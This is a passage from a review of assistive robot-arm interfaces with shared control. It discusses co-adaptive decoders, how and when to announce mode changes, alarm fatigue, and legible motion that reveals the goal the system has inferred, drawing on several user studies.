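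### When both sides learn

Designers of an interface that learns have to plan for its user learning too. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* notes that feedback from brain–machine interfaces engages the brain's own learning mechanisms, which changes the engineering problem.

Suppose a cursor goes 10 degrees too far to the left. If the user aims 10 degrees further right and the software also rotates the mapping 10 degrees to the right, the next movement goes 10 degrees too far to the right. If both keep correcting the full error, the cursor keeps alternating between left and right. If the user corrects a fraction u of the error and the software a fraction d, the share that remains is 1 − u − d. When u is 0.8, a tenth of the error remains if the software corrects 0.1, but if it corrects 0.9, the next error is 70% as large and in the opposite direction.

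Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tested the effect of the software's learning speed. Fourteen people used the muscles of one forearm to make a cursor follow a moving target. A decoder, the software that turns muscle signals into cursor movement, started each five-minute trial with random settings and then adapted. With a fast-learning decoder, people tracked the target less accurately throughout the trial than with a slow one, and they improved less. The way they responded also seemed to change less, perhaps because the decoder changed again before they could adjust to it.

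The thesis also varied a setting that penalized the decoder for amplifying muscle signals strongly. Changing it affected how strongly users responded, but not how well they tracked the target. A setting that users never see can therefore change how hard they work. This could be useful in rehabilitation. Sam Burden, one of the researchers, suggests in Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that rehabilitation devices could encourage muscle activity that people find hard to produce when instructed.

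Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the experiment can't separate the user's learning from the decoder's. The researchers estimated how each user responds by fitting a straight line relating the situation on the screen to the muscle signals, but the decoder affects which situations arise. For example, a user's effort might rise in proportion to the error up to 2 cm and then stay at its maximum. The fitted line would show half a unit of effort per centimetre while errors are around 4 cm, and a full unit once a better decoder reduces them to 1 cm. The user would appear to respond twice as strongly, even though their way of responding hasn't changed.

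Waggoner also proves that a user can change without the estimate changing. The criticism therefore weakens the findings about how users' responses changed, including the effect on their effort. It doesn't affect the finding that people tracked the target less well with the fast decoder, because Madduri measured that directly. There is also evidence that users learned, because they did better in the second half of the session than in the first under the same decoder conditions, even though the decoder started afresh in every trial. To measure the user's part separately, Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder, or running longer experiments that restart it less often.

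Researchers also disagree about whether the software should keep learning at all. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) conclude that, under the assumptions of their mathematical framework, a system that adapts along with its user can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. But in the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (2021), adaptation by both the user and the software worked better than adaptation by the user alone.

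These results are compatible, because users can adapt to an ordinary fixed mapping even though it isn't the best possible one. On a joystick-controlled arm, pushing left produces much the same signal for everyone, so designers have a fair chance of finding a good mapping in advance and can then leave the learning to the user. With muscle signals, eye movements or brain implants, the right mapping differs from person to person and may drift within an hour, so the software has to keep learning, but it should change slowly enough for the user to keep up.

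## Announcing a change

A system need not announce updates that leave the effect of the user's input unchanged. But when a push that used to lift a robot arm's hand will now tilt it, the user has to know before the next push. The designer has to decide what to announce, whether to announce it before or after the change, which sense to use, and how much detail to give.

### The goal and the path

After the mode changes, users need to know what the next push will do. If the system has inferred a new goal, they need to know whether that goal is correct.

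Belsare and colleagues tested how much it helps to show the inferred goal. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus steered a Kinova arm with a game controller. In one task, they put sports drinks and mustard bottles on the correct shelves. In the other, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can from a cluttered table and put them in recycling bins. Everyone tried the arm without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus each of four displays:

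- **Simple visual:** a tablet showed a box around the inferred goal.
- **Detailed visual:** the tablet showed boxes around all the candidates, with their names and the system's confidence in each.
- **Simple speech:** a voice named the new goal whenever the inferred goal changed.
- **Detailed speech:** the voice listed every candidate above 40% confidence, with its percentage.

The software that inferred the goal and blended the commands was the same in all five assisted versions, which differed only in the feedback.

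In both tasks, all four displays significantly increased the share of time that the inferred goal matched the participant's assigned goal. All four also reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed. The displays did not differ significantly on either measure.

Users with a display probably make fewer corrections because they can see what the arm has inferred, so they don't need exploratory pushes that could cause a wrong inference. Belsare and colleagues treat each change of the inferred goal as a sign that the user made a correction. This measure is indirect, but the inference depends on the joystick, so fewer changes do suggest steadier steering.

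The effect on trust was less consistent. In the recycling task, the simple visual display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, the only significant increase among eight comparisons (four displays in two tasks). The same display raised trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results therefore do not show that the display builds trust only on a cluttered table. With 25 people, the experiment could detect the improvement in coordination much more reliably than a gain in trust.

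Knowing which goal the system has inferred may not be enough to make users let go of the controls. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, had 27 people steer a robot to grasp four objects on a table. The participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which draw graphics over the wearer's view. One group saw no information about the assistance, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and a row of virtual grippers along the path the assistance intended to follow. Each person used three levels of assistance, with user authority set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.01.

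| Average result | No display | Goal | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement with no user input | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability, from 1 to 5 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 63 | 65 | 77 |

People who saw the goal and the path left significantly more of the movement to the robot and found it significantly more predictable than people who saw nothing. Showing the goal alone made no significant difference. Usability scores rose too, but not significantly.

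This fits with the results from Belsare and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. A box around the object is enough for users to see whether they need to correct the inference. But an arm sometimes has to swing away from an object before grasping it, and a user who can see only the goal may still mistake the swing for an error and intervene.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody in the experiment by Brooks and Szafir saw the path without the goal, so the path alone might have worked just as well. Each person also saw only one kind of display, which makes small differences harder to detect than if everyone had tried every kind.

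*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* also reports that users gave less input when the robot communicated its estimate of their goal.

In that 2024 paper's in-person experiment, users also significantly preferred the robot that did this. A display can also help a designer interpret inaction. If it shows the right goal and the user does nothing, they probably agree with it, whereas inaction without a display may only mean that they haven't noticed the error yet.

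### Before the change or after it

A notification after the change can report exactly what happened, but by then the user may already have pushed the stick. A notification before the change gives the user time to prepare, but the system has to predict the change correctly.

Users of an earlier adaptive mapping had complained that they couldn't tell which combination of movements would come next. *In Time and Space* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by showing the next mapping alongside the current one. Twenty-four people aged 19 to 37, none of whom reported a motor impairment, steered a simulated JACO arm in virtual reality. In each trial, they picked up a blue block and put it on a red target. Everyone used three versions of the controls, with eight practice trials and 24 measured trials for each, for a total of 1,728 measured trials.

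One version had four fixed modes and a two-axis stick, while the two adaptive versions used only one axis. Pushing the stick forward moved the gripper along a light blue arrow, and pulling back reversed it. A script that knew the positions of the block and the target calculated five possible movements. The first combined moving, turning, and opening or closing the fingers, and the others were simpler. Users pressed a button to change to a new suggestion or step through the alternatives.

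A dark blue arrow showed the best suggestion, and the adaptive versions differed in when it appeared. In the continuous version, it was always visible and changed as the arm moved. In the threshold version, it appeared only when the suggestion differed from the current movement by 20%, along with a short vibration of the controller and a tone. On the researchers' scale, 0% meant the same direction and 100% meant the opposite direction. If the scale varies linearly with the cosine of the angle, 20% corresponds to a turn of about 53 degrees.

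| Average per trial | Fixed modes | Continuous preview | Preview at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (21 people) | 31.0 s | 16.6 s | 16.5 s |
| Mode switches (22 people) | 19.6 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Workload, out of 100 (24 people, rated once per version) | 34.2 | 23.2 | 22.7 |

Both adaptive versions were significantly better than the fixed modes on all three measures. But the halved time can't be attributed to the preview alone, because Pascher and colleagues had also reduced the stick to one axis. Their script could put a whole grasping movement on that axis, which no fixed mode could do. A one-axis version without the preview would have shown how much the preview contributed.

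The two adaptive versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The researchers had expected the continuous version to be faster but more tiring, since users had to keep checking the arrow, and the threshold version to interrupt them. There are several likely reasons why this didn't happen:

- Both versions showed the same suggestions before the user had to decide, and neither changed the mapping until the user pressed the button.
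- Their strengths may have offset each other. With the signal, people "did not have to think a lot", while the continuous preview left them freer to experiment but sometimes unsure when to switch.
- Individual preferences varied, so averages could hide them. The continuous version had the best average rank (1.67, against 2.04 for the threshold version and 2.29 for the fixed modes), but the differences were not significant.
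- The script knew the target, so it cost users little to follow its suggestions without checking them.

The last of these might not hold at home. One participant tried the threshold version with their eyes closed and found it "worked surprisingly well". Another said they would "draw a blank" when something went wrong, because they had forgotten there were other options. With a less accurate system, a signal that people obey automatically could do more harm than an arrow they have to judge for themselves.

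These previews needed no countdown, because the user chose when to switch. If the system makes the switch itself, it has to warn the user early enough for them to react. A user who takes a second to notice a signal and another half-second to stop pushing needs at least 1.5 seconds' warning. An arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 15 cm in that time. It is often simpler to stop the arm, show the new mapping, and wait for the user to release the stick and push again.

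Some changes are hard to announce in advance. For example, the inferred goal can change because of a push the user has only just made. A mode change that depends on position is easier to announce, because the display can show the next mode and its condition, such as "wrist mode when the fork reaches the plate". Armed modes in a cockpit are shown in a similar way. The message remains accurate even if the user turns back before then.

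### Which sense to use

Visual displays are good at showing where things are and which way they will move. Participants in the experiment by Belsare and colleagues said they understood the robot's plan better, and trusted the robot more, with visual feedback than with speech. But a display works only if the user is looking at it.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* describes an experiment by Sklar and Sarter on how pilots notice changes in a cockpit computer's status. Pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes. Those who felt a vibration on the wrist, with or without a visual cue, noticed nearly all of them. The pilots who felt vibrations also usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case took about two seconds instead of five.

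However, pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm that wore the device to work the aircraft's controls. The joystick hand may therefore be the wrong place for a signal to someone steering a robot arm. Some people who need a robot arm also have reduced feeling in their hands or arms, so the designer has to find a place where the particular user can feel the signal.

Drivers have the same difficulty with visual displays. In the experiment reported in *Adaptive automation*, a bar on the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but drivers busy changing a CD found it hard to tell whether it had taken control.

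*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among thirty people, in three groups of ten, who each steered two robot arms at once. They held a handle for each arm and watched the workspace through a camera. In two of the groups, the system could take over one arm to help with part of a task, and messages on the screen announced this. In the group whose assistance depended on the geometry of the task, people concentrated so hard on the camera view that they overlooked the messages, and minor conflicts over control followed.

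The handle also moved by itself while the robot was in charge, so users could feel that they no longer controlled that arm. This cue is hard to miss, but it comes only after the robot has started moving. Liang and colleagues did not test the messages and the moving handle separately, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each helped.

Touch can get a user's attention quickly but can't convey much detail. A review of earlier work in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) concludes that touch prompts fast corrections but is limited in showing what the automation will do next. Designers can use simple codes, like those of the car in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*. Two soft jerks of the steering wheel meant that the automation had started, and three stronger ones meant that it had stopped. The car also played two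 descending notes when the driver had to take back control of the steering, and three when the driver had to take back control of the speed as well. An arm could use one to four pulses for its four modes, but the user would have to count them and remember the code, which is no easier than remembering the JACO's pattern of lights.

Messages are easier to tell apart when they use different kinds of touch. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) used wristbands to tell people about the grip of simulated robot hands. These signals did not announce changes of control, but they raise the same design problem. In the first experiment, 12 people preferred a steady squeeze to confirm a firm grip and a vibration to warn that a fragile cube was about to break. The two messages were hard to distinguish when both used vibration.

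The wristbands helped more when the user's eyes were busier. In a one-handed task with another 12 people, they were not clearly better than a coloured overlay on the gripper or pressure on the fingertips. In a two-handed task with 20 people, participants liked the wristbands best. They rated their awareness of the robot and the objects at 4.15 with the wristbands, 3.25 with fingertip pressure and 2.25 with no feedback. One participant said of the visual display, "I don't notice the color of the back hand".

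Touch had drawbacks too. One participant eventually stopped noticing the constant pressure on their fingertips. Another sometimes broke the cube in one gripper when a warning about the other gripper startled them. A sudden buzz could also make someone jerk the joystick, so it is safer to stop the arm before giving a strong signal.

### A lasting display and an occasional prompt

A designer can also combine a constant visual display with a touch signal for the moments when the user has to act. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* with ten people, who had to guide a robot arm while playing a computer game and couldn't watch both at once. A headset showed the paths the robot estimated to be likely. When the robot needed guidance, a wristband squeezed the user's wrist and vibrated in a pattern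 that suggested which way to steer, such as up or down.

With both devices, people spent less time steering and conveyed their goal more efficiently than with either device alone or with a display on the game's screen. They scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, with or without the headset. Some found the headset uncomfortable, which may have made the visual display seem worse than it was.

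The researchers also worked out when the wristband should prompt the user. At each moment, the system calculates how much worse its own next movement would be than the best movement for each possible goal, and weights the results by how likely each goal is:

need for guidance = sum over goals of [probability of the goal × (value of the best movement − value of the robot's movement)]

Suppose the user wants to put a cup on one of two shelves, which are 30 cm apart and equally likely to be the target. The arm moves in 1 cm steps toward the point halfway between them. Under the researchers' measure of value, which is based on squared distance, the need for guidance rises from 3.7 when the cup is 60 cm from the shelves to 10 at 20 cm. With a threshold of 8, the wristband would prompt the user at about 26 cm. Before that, either shelf requires nearly the same movement, so there is little reason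 to interrupt.

This rule doesn't detect confident mistakes. If the system is certain that the user wants the top shelf, its own movement is the best one for that goal, and the calculated need for guidance is zero even if the user wants the bottom shelf. The wristband stays still, and only the visual display can reveal the error. Prompts therefore can't replace a display that the user can check at any time.

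### How much detail to give

In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, participants chose their favourite version after each task. Their preferences changed between the two tasks:

| Favourite version | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple visual | 6 people | 12 people |
| Detailed visual | 13 people | 4 people |
| Simple speech | 3 people | 4 people |
| Detailed speech | Nobody | 2 people |
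| Assistance without a display | 2 people | 1 person |
| No assistance | 1 person | 2 people |

The shelving task involved only two kinds of item, so the detailed display remained easy to read. The recycling task had six objects close together, each with its own box, name and percentage. One participant liked seeing the confidence figures while shelving, but in the recycling task "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Practice may also have played a part, since people who already understand a system may want less information about it. The researchers randomized the order of the versions within each task but do not report randomizing the order of the tasks.

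Detailed speech was the least popular of the displays. One participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". The researchers' example announcement, which gives percentages for a bottle and a cup, is 21 words long and takes about eight seconds at 150 words a minute. The inferred goal may have changed again before it ends. A voice is also much harder to ignore than extra numbers on a screen. Some participants did like the simple spoken version, because hearing just the name of the new object let them keep their eyes on the task.

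General design advice sometimes recommends the opposite. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends numbers and icons for simple, predictable situations, and continuous displays with more context for complex and uncertain ones. Its 14 guidelines draw on 120 articles and practitioner feedback, but the researchers acknowledge that they still need testing in practice. More context probably helps someone monitoring a system with time to study the screen. A person steering a fork toward their mouth does not have that time, so the results from Belsare and colleagues are a better guide for them. The arm can show the inferred goal by default and offer the alternatives on request.

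### Too many signals

People who receive many signals that need no response may begin to ignore them all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the threshold version that Pascher and colleagues tested, participants switched 9.3 times in 16.5 seconds on average. If most of those switches followed a signal, the controller buzzed and beeped about once every two seconds. Some participants found the signals irritating, and one said five more minutes would be "too annoying". Another suggested several levels of intensity instead of a single loud beep.

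The earlier calculation about automatic switching can help to decide whether a signal is worthwhile. Suppose it lets users notice a wrong switch after 1 second instead of 4. It saves 3 seconds when the switch is wrong and nothing when it is right. If the system is right with probability p, the average benefit per switch in seconds is

benefit of the signal = 3 · (1 − p)

That is 0.9 seconds if the system is right 70% of the time, 0.3 seconds at 90%, and 0.06 seconds at 98%. A beep that takes 0.3 seconds of the user's attention is therefore well worth it at 70%, breaks even at 90%, and wastes time at 98%, so the same signal can become a nuisance as the system improves.

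If noticing the error sooner also prevents a spill that takes a minute to clean up in one out of ten wrong switches, the signal saves an average of 9 seconds per wrong switch. At 98% accuracy, that is 0.18 seconds per switch, still less than the time lost to the beep. But a burn would be far more serious than a spill. Strong signals therefore make sense for changes that are uncertain or dangerous, while the rest can be shown only on the permanent display.

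Announcements can also switch back and forth rapidly. If the tissue and the cup are almost equally likely goals, small joystick movements can change which one the system ranks first. A system that announces every change could then say "tissue, cup, tissue" within a few seconds. Belsare and colleagues note that participants found speech harder to cope with when the inferred goal changed rapidly.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence to switch goals than to keep the current one. With two possible goals, the system could keep the tissue as the inferred goal until the probability of the cup reaches 60%, and then keep the cup until the tissue reaches 60%. Swings between 45% and 55% would no longer cause changes. The same rule could prevent the button swaps in Goldau and Frese's experiment.

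A time limit also helps. One of the assistance methods that Liang and colleagues tested responded to signs of frustration, stress, tiredness or sadness. It started only after the estimated probability of these states had stayed above a threshold for one second and enough time had passed since the last intervention. Once the assistance had begun, a lower estimate alone did not end it. These rules prevent rapid switching, but they don't make the estimate correct. When choosing among seven states, the software identified the user's state correctly in only 26% of cases.

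These remedies should apply to the change itself as well as its announcement. If the system delays only the announcement, the arm may already be moving toward the cup while the screen still shows the tissue. This is worse than a silent change because the display is wrong. But delaying the change by one second could let an arm moving at 10 cm a second go 10 cm toward the wrong object. The system can reduce this distance by contributing less to the motion until one goal is clearly more likely than the others.

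### A procedure for choosing notifications

Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how strongly they intervene in the user's work. The mildest only show information, while stronger ones highlight it, make a recommendation, or interrupt the user until they respond. The strongest take control. By this ranking, an automatic mode change is among the strongest interventions, and a silent one gives the user no notice. Their guidelines and the experiments suggest the following steps.

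1. **List the changes.** For every change of mode, mapping, inferred goal or user authority, write down what the same push does before and after it. Leave out adjustments that make no practical difference to the user.
2. **Design the permanent display.** Put the current mode and what a push will do close to where the user is looking, usually near the gripper. Add the inferred goal if there is one, the planned path if the user is supposed to let go, and the next mode with the condition that will trigger it.
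3. **Choose the mildest notice that works.** Start with a change on the display, and add sound or touch only if users miss it or if a wrong push could cause harm.
4. **Set the timing.** Announce the change beforehand if the system can predict it. Otherwise, stop the arm if it is safe to do so, and wait for a new push before using the new mapping.
5. **Pick a sense that is free.** Someone watching a fork may notice a short sound or a vibration on the arm that isn't steering. Give each message a signal that users can't easily confuse with another, and check that the particular user can see, hear or feel it.
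6. **Prevent flicker.** Require clear evidence and a minimum time between changes, and count how many signals the user gets during an ordinary meal.
7. **Leave the user in charge.** Let them adjust the strength and frequency of the signals, and give them a quick way to undo a change or take full control.
8. **Try the signals during the real task.** Huang and colleagues found that some touch patterns that earlier research had recommended were too complex to interpret while steering a robot, and others were too simple to convey what the user needed to know.

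## Showing the system's intention through its movement

Someone steering a fork toward their plate is already watching the arm, so a designer can use the arm's movement to show which goal the system has inferred. The user doesn't have to look at a screen, wear a wristband or learn a code. But the quickest path to one object is often almost the same as the quickest path to the object beside it, so the user can't always tell from an efficient movement which object the system has inferred.

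### Judging a whole path

Suppose a tissue and a cup are both 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, the tissue 4 cm left of centre and the cup 4 cm right. The hand starts moving straight toward the tissue. Dragan and colleagues' 2013 model estimates how soon an observer could tell which object the hand is heading for.

The model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest one. An observer who doesn't know the goal can use the same expectation in reverse, by considering how much closer the movement so far has brought the robot to each candidate:

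probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(lowest cost from the start − lowest cost from here)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The legibility of a path is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments given more weight, for example by weighting each moment by the time remaining.

If each centimetre of travel carries a penalty of one unit and the two objects are equally likely at first, an observer who has watched the first quarter of the direct path gives the tissue a probability of 57%. If the hand has instead swung out to a point 10 cm ahead and 6 cm to the left, the probability is 83%. The swing adds only about 1.5 cm to the whole path.

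Those 1.5 cm also make the path less predictable, because predictability in this model falls as the cost rises. That loss is worth accepting when the observer doesn't know the goal. But the user of an assistive arm knows the goal and expects the arm to go straight to the tissue, so a swing to the left can look like a mistake even though it is meant to confirm that the system has understood them.

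### How much exaggeration people can follow

With two possible goals, a wider swing always scores higher under the formula. Dragan and Srinivasa proved this in *Generating Legible Motion*, after building a planner that starts with the most predictable path and makes it more legible step by step. When left to run, the planner kept moving the path away from the other object, without limit.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed online participants slow videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals and asked them to stop the video once they were confident which goal it was heading for. They tested seven paths, from direct to very exaggerated, and collected 297 valid answers. Moderately exaggerated paths were significantly more legible than the direct one, but exaggerating further brought no gain past a certain point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident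 about the goal when the path was moderately exaggerated than when it was most exaggerated, and the most exaggerated path led more of them to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The planner therefore needs a limit on how inefficient the path can be.

In some scenes, exaggerating the arm's movement would mislead the user. If a glass stood to the left of the tissue, a swing to the left would suggest the glass, so the direct path to the tissue would be the clearest. Obstacles cause a different problem. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moved the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that side distinguished the goals better. An arm that does this near a full glass may alarm the user even if its goal is clear.

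It is also hard to know what people expect of a real arm, which has an elbow and a wrist as well as a hand. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that they only assume people expect it to take straight, efficient paths. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, suggest instead learning the expectation from people's demonstrations of movements they consider natural. The model would then give less weight to movements that make users intervene. They haven't yet tested whether this matches what users find predictable.

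Movement that makes a robot's goal clear helps people who work beside it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. People identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with the direct path when the cups were close together, but legible motion made no difference when they were far apart.

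Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion, but their trust in the robot was not significantly higher than with the direct path. They also tended to rate legible motion as more predictable, although it was designed to leave the direct path. When 16 other people watched videos without having to work out the goal, they chose the direct path as the one they would have expected about 70% of the time. People may therefore call a movement predictable because it was easy to work with, not because they could have foreseen it.

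### Choosing each step while the user steers

A planner can't work out a whole path in advance if the user may push the joystick at any moment. Liu and colleagues' system therefore scores one small movement at a time and chooses a new one 30 times a second.

The score comes from the model that the system already uses to infer the goal. In that model, a user is more likely to choose an action that brings the hand closer to what they want and takes little effort. The system applies it to the robot's own movement, as if the user had made it:

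score = log(probability of the movement if the user wanted the inferred goal) − log(probability of the movement if the user wanted the closest rival)

The closest rival is whichever other goal fits the movement best. A score near zero means that the movement suits both goals about equally, and a negative score means that it suits the rival better. The robot then chooses the movement with the highest value of

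λ × score − distance left to the inferred goal

The weight λ sets how much clarity counts against progress. At zero, the robot gives ordinary assistance along the shortest path.

Suppose every step is 1 cm long, so effort is the same in each direction, and each centimetre of progress changes the log-probability by 1. The hand starts midway between the tissue and the cup, so the other terms cancel and the score is the progress toward the tissue minus the progress toward the cup. The totals below leave out the starting distance, which is the same for every step.

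| Direction of the step | Closer to the tissue | Closer to the cup | Score | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the tissue (6° left) | 1.00 cm | 0.98 cm | 0.02 | **1.00** | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 17° left | 0.98 cm | 0.92 cm | 0.06 | 0.98 | **1.04** | 1.27 |
| 48° left | 0.74 cm | 0.59 cm | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.49** |

Setting λ to 1 triples the score and reduces the robot's progress by 2%. Setting it to 5 reduces progress by about a quarter. In this layout, the best first step points (1 + 2λ) times as far to the side as the tissue really is. When λ is 5, the hand starts moving as though the tissue were 44 cm left of centre instead of 4 cm.

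Over a movement, these scores add up to roughly the logarithm of the odds in the 2013 model, so a small difference at each step soon becomes a clear signal. No single value of λ suits every system, because λ trades off a pure number against a distance. Its effect depends on the unit of distance, such as centimetres or pixels, and on the model of the user.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues propose a more uniform scale in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025). They rank many sample paths by legibility, so a designer can request any level from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as clear as possible). Their system produced the requested range in simulated reaching tasks, but they haven't tested it with people.

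The user sees only part of the exaggeration, because the arm blends the robot's movement with their own input. If both have equal weight, and the user pushes straight at the tissue while the robot steers 48 degrees to the left, the arm heads about 27 degrees to the left. If the user lets go, the arm heads the full 48 degrees to the left.

### Experiments on a screen and with a real arm

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two objects only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the start. Each person completed five trials at each of three settings, in random order. Every trial paused halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. They later tried each setting once more and rated it.

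| Result | Standard assistance (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Participant named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, from 1 to 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, from 1 to 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Guessing between the two goals would be right 50% of the time, so by the halfway point people could tell almost nothing from standard assistance about which goal the system had inferred. Legible motion made the inferred goal obvious by then. Participants also pushed the stick significantly less with either legible setting than with standard assistance.

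The results for the two questions are identical under legible motion, which suggests that the system nearly always inferred the right goal. A participant who felt understood could then answer the second question by naming their own goal. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize a correct inference, but it is weaker evidence that they can identify a wrong one.

The high setting was hardly better than the medium one, except for intuitiveness. Some participants found it too assertive and rated it lower for collaboration, even though they found the movement clear. A designer should therefore start with a low λ and raise it only until users can identify the goal.

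Liu and colleagues then had 15 people steer a six-jointed arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each person completed five trials with standard assistance and five with λ set to 1. This time the researchers did not pause the trials to ask about the goal, because stopping the arm midway could have been unsafe.

With legible motion, average intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10, and collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Control effort, the average strength of the user's input during a trial, fell by 27%. Trials took 12% longer, up from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, and the statistical result implies that every participant was slower. Because trials took longer, total input per reach fell by less than 27%. Multiplying average effort by average duration suggests a drop of about 18%.

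For someone who tires quickly, the reduced effort is probably worth an extra second. It also fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that people let go sooner once they can see that the arm has inferred the right goal. But the researchers didn't ask participants who used the real arm which goal it had inferred, so they can't confirm that this is why effort fell.

They also conclude that intuitiveness is the main driver of good collaboration, since ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.93. This conclusion is too strong, because participants gave both ratings together after each trial, and someone who liked a trial may have scored it highly on both.

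Neither experiment measured trust, but the tea experiment did and found no significant gain over the direct path. Liu and colleagues also tested only two targets at a time. Their method may be less effective on a crowded table, where the closest alternative target can be on either side. Objects in a line are also difficult. If the cup is directly behind the tissue, a small step in any direction changes the hand's distance to both by almost the same amount, so the score is close to zero whatever the robot does.

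### When the guess is wrong or the user resists

Legible motion should make a wrong guess easier to notice, but it also makes the mistake larger. Suppose the user wants the tissue, the system predicts the cup with high confidence, and the user's and robot's inputs have equal weight. With standard assistance, the two inputs average out, so the hand moves straight ahead between the two objects and nothing looks wrong. With λ at 5, the hand veers about 21 degrees to the right. The user can see the error at once, but where the arm would normally have travelled 10 cm, the hand also ends up about 3 cm off to the side. A box on a screen, like the one Belsare and colleagues tested, would show the same error without moving the hand.

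Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and they acknowledge that a clear, forceful movement toward the wrong object could be harder for the user to overcome. A 2012 experiment suggests that this gap is serious. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, eight students controlled a robot by moving their own arms and reached for the farther of two objects. The assistance moved the robot toward either the right object or the wrong one. One version took over once its confidence passed a threshold, and the other never took full control.

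When the assistance was wrong, the forceful version was significantly slower than the mild one, and users clearly preferred the mild one. They said they stopped trusting the forceful version after seeing the robot make a mistake, and they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Legible motion could help them tell, but they would still have to struggle for control. The robot could exaggerate its movement early on, while the user still has most of the control, and take more only if the user doesn't object.

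A user may also resist when the system's guess is right. If the arm swings left on its way to the tissue, someone who expects the direct path may push right to straighten it. To do so with equal weights and λ at 5, they would have to push 36 degrees to the right of straight ahead, but the cup is only 6 degrees to the right. The system would treat this push as strong evidence that the user wants the cup. The fall in effort suggests that few of Liu and colleagues' participants reacted this way, but their real arm used a much lower setting than their simulation, and on a different scale.

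### Which changes the user can see

Movement can clearly show that the inferred goal has changed. With λ at 5, a switch from the tissue to the cup turns the robot's first step from 48 degrees left to 48 degrees right. With standard assistance, the direction changes by only 11 degrees. However, the arm may swing back and forth if the inferred goal keeps switching. The score depends only on which goal is more likely, so the robot exaggerates its movement just as much at 51% confidence as at 99%. The changing authority reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the robot always contributes at least 40% of the motion in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The rule that keeps announcements from flickering would also help here, and a designer could increase λ as the system's confidence rises.

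A change in user authority is harder to see, because it barely affects the movement while the user and the robot agree. A new mode or mapping is the hardest to see from movement. After the arm has switched from lifting the hand to turning the wrist, it looks the same as before, so the user only discovers the switch when the arm moves in a way they didn't want. A system that only changes modes, like the simulated robot that Herlant and colleagues tested, also makes no movements of its own that a designer could make more legible. The arm could turn its wrist slightly to show that it is in wrist mode, but an unrequested movement could spill a drink or startle someone being fed, so arrows that show what each push would do are safer.

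Movement can, however, teach people how the system interprets their input. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a method in which the robot finds the input that would most quickly raise its confidence in the goal it already estimates is likely, then moves the arm in that direction. The user can then copy the movement with the joystick. The method limits how much progress the robot may give up, so that the movement stays useful.

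Twenty-seven people used the arm to reach for a soup can or a notepad. One group saw the demonstrations, one read written instructions, and one had neither. People who saw the demonstrations were the most likely to finish the task with less input than average. They also did best when the researchers introduced an unintuitive rule, under which small left-and-right movements of the stick meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "reach for the can". But when participants later steered the arm without assistance, their input was barely clearer than before they had practised, in all three groups.

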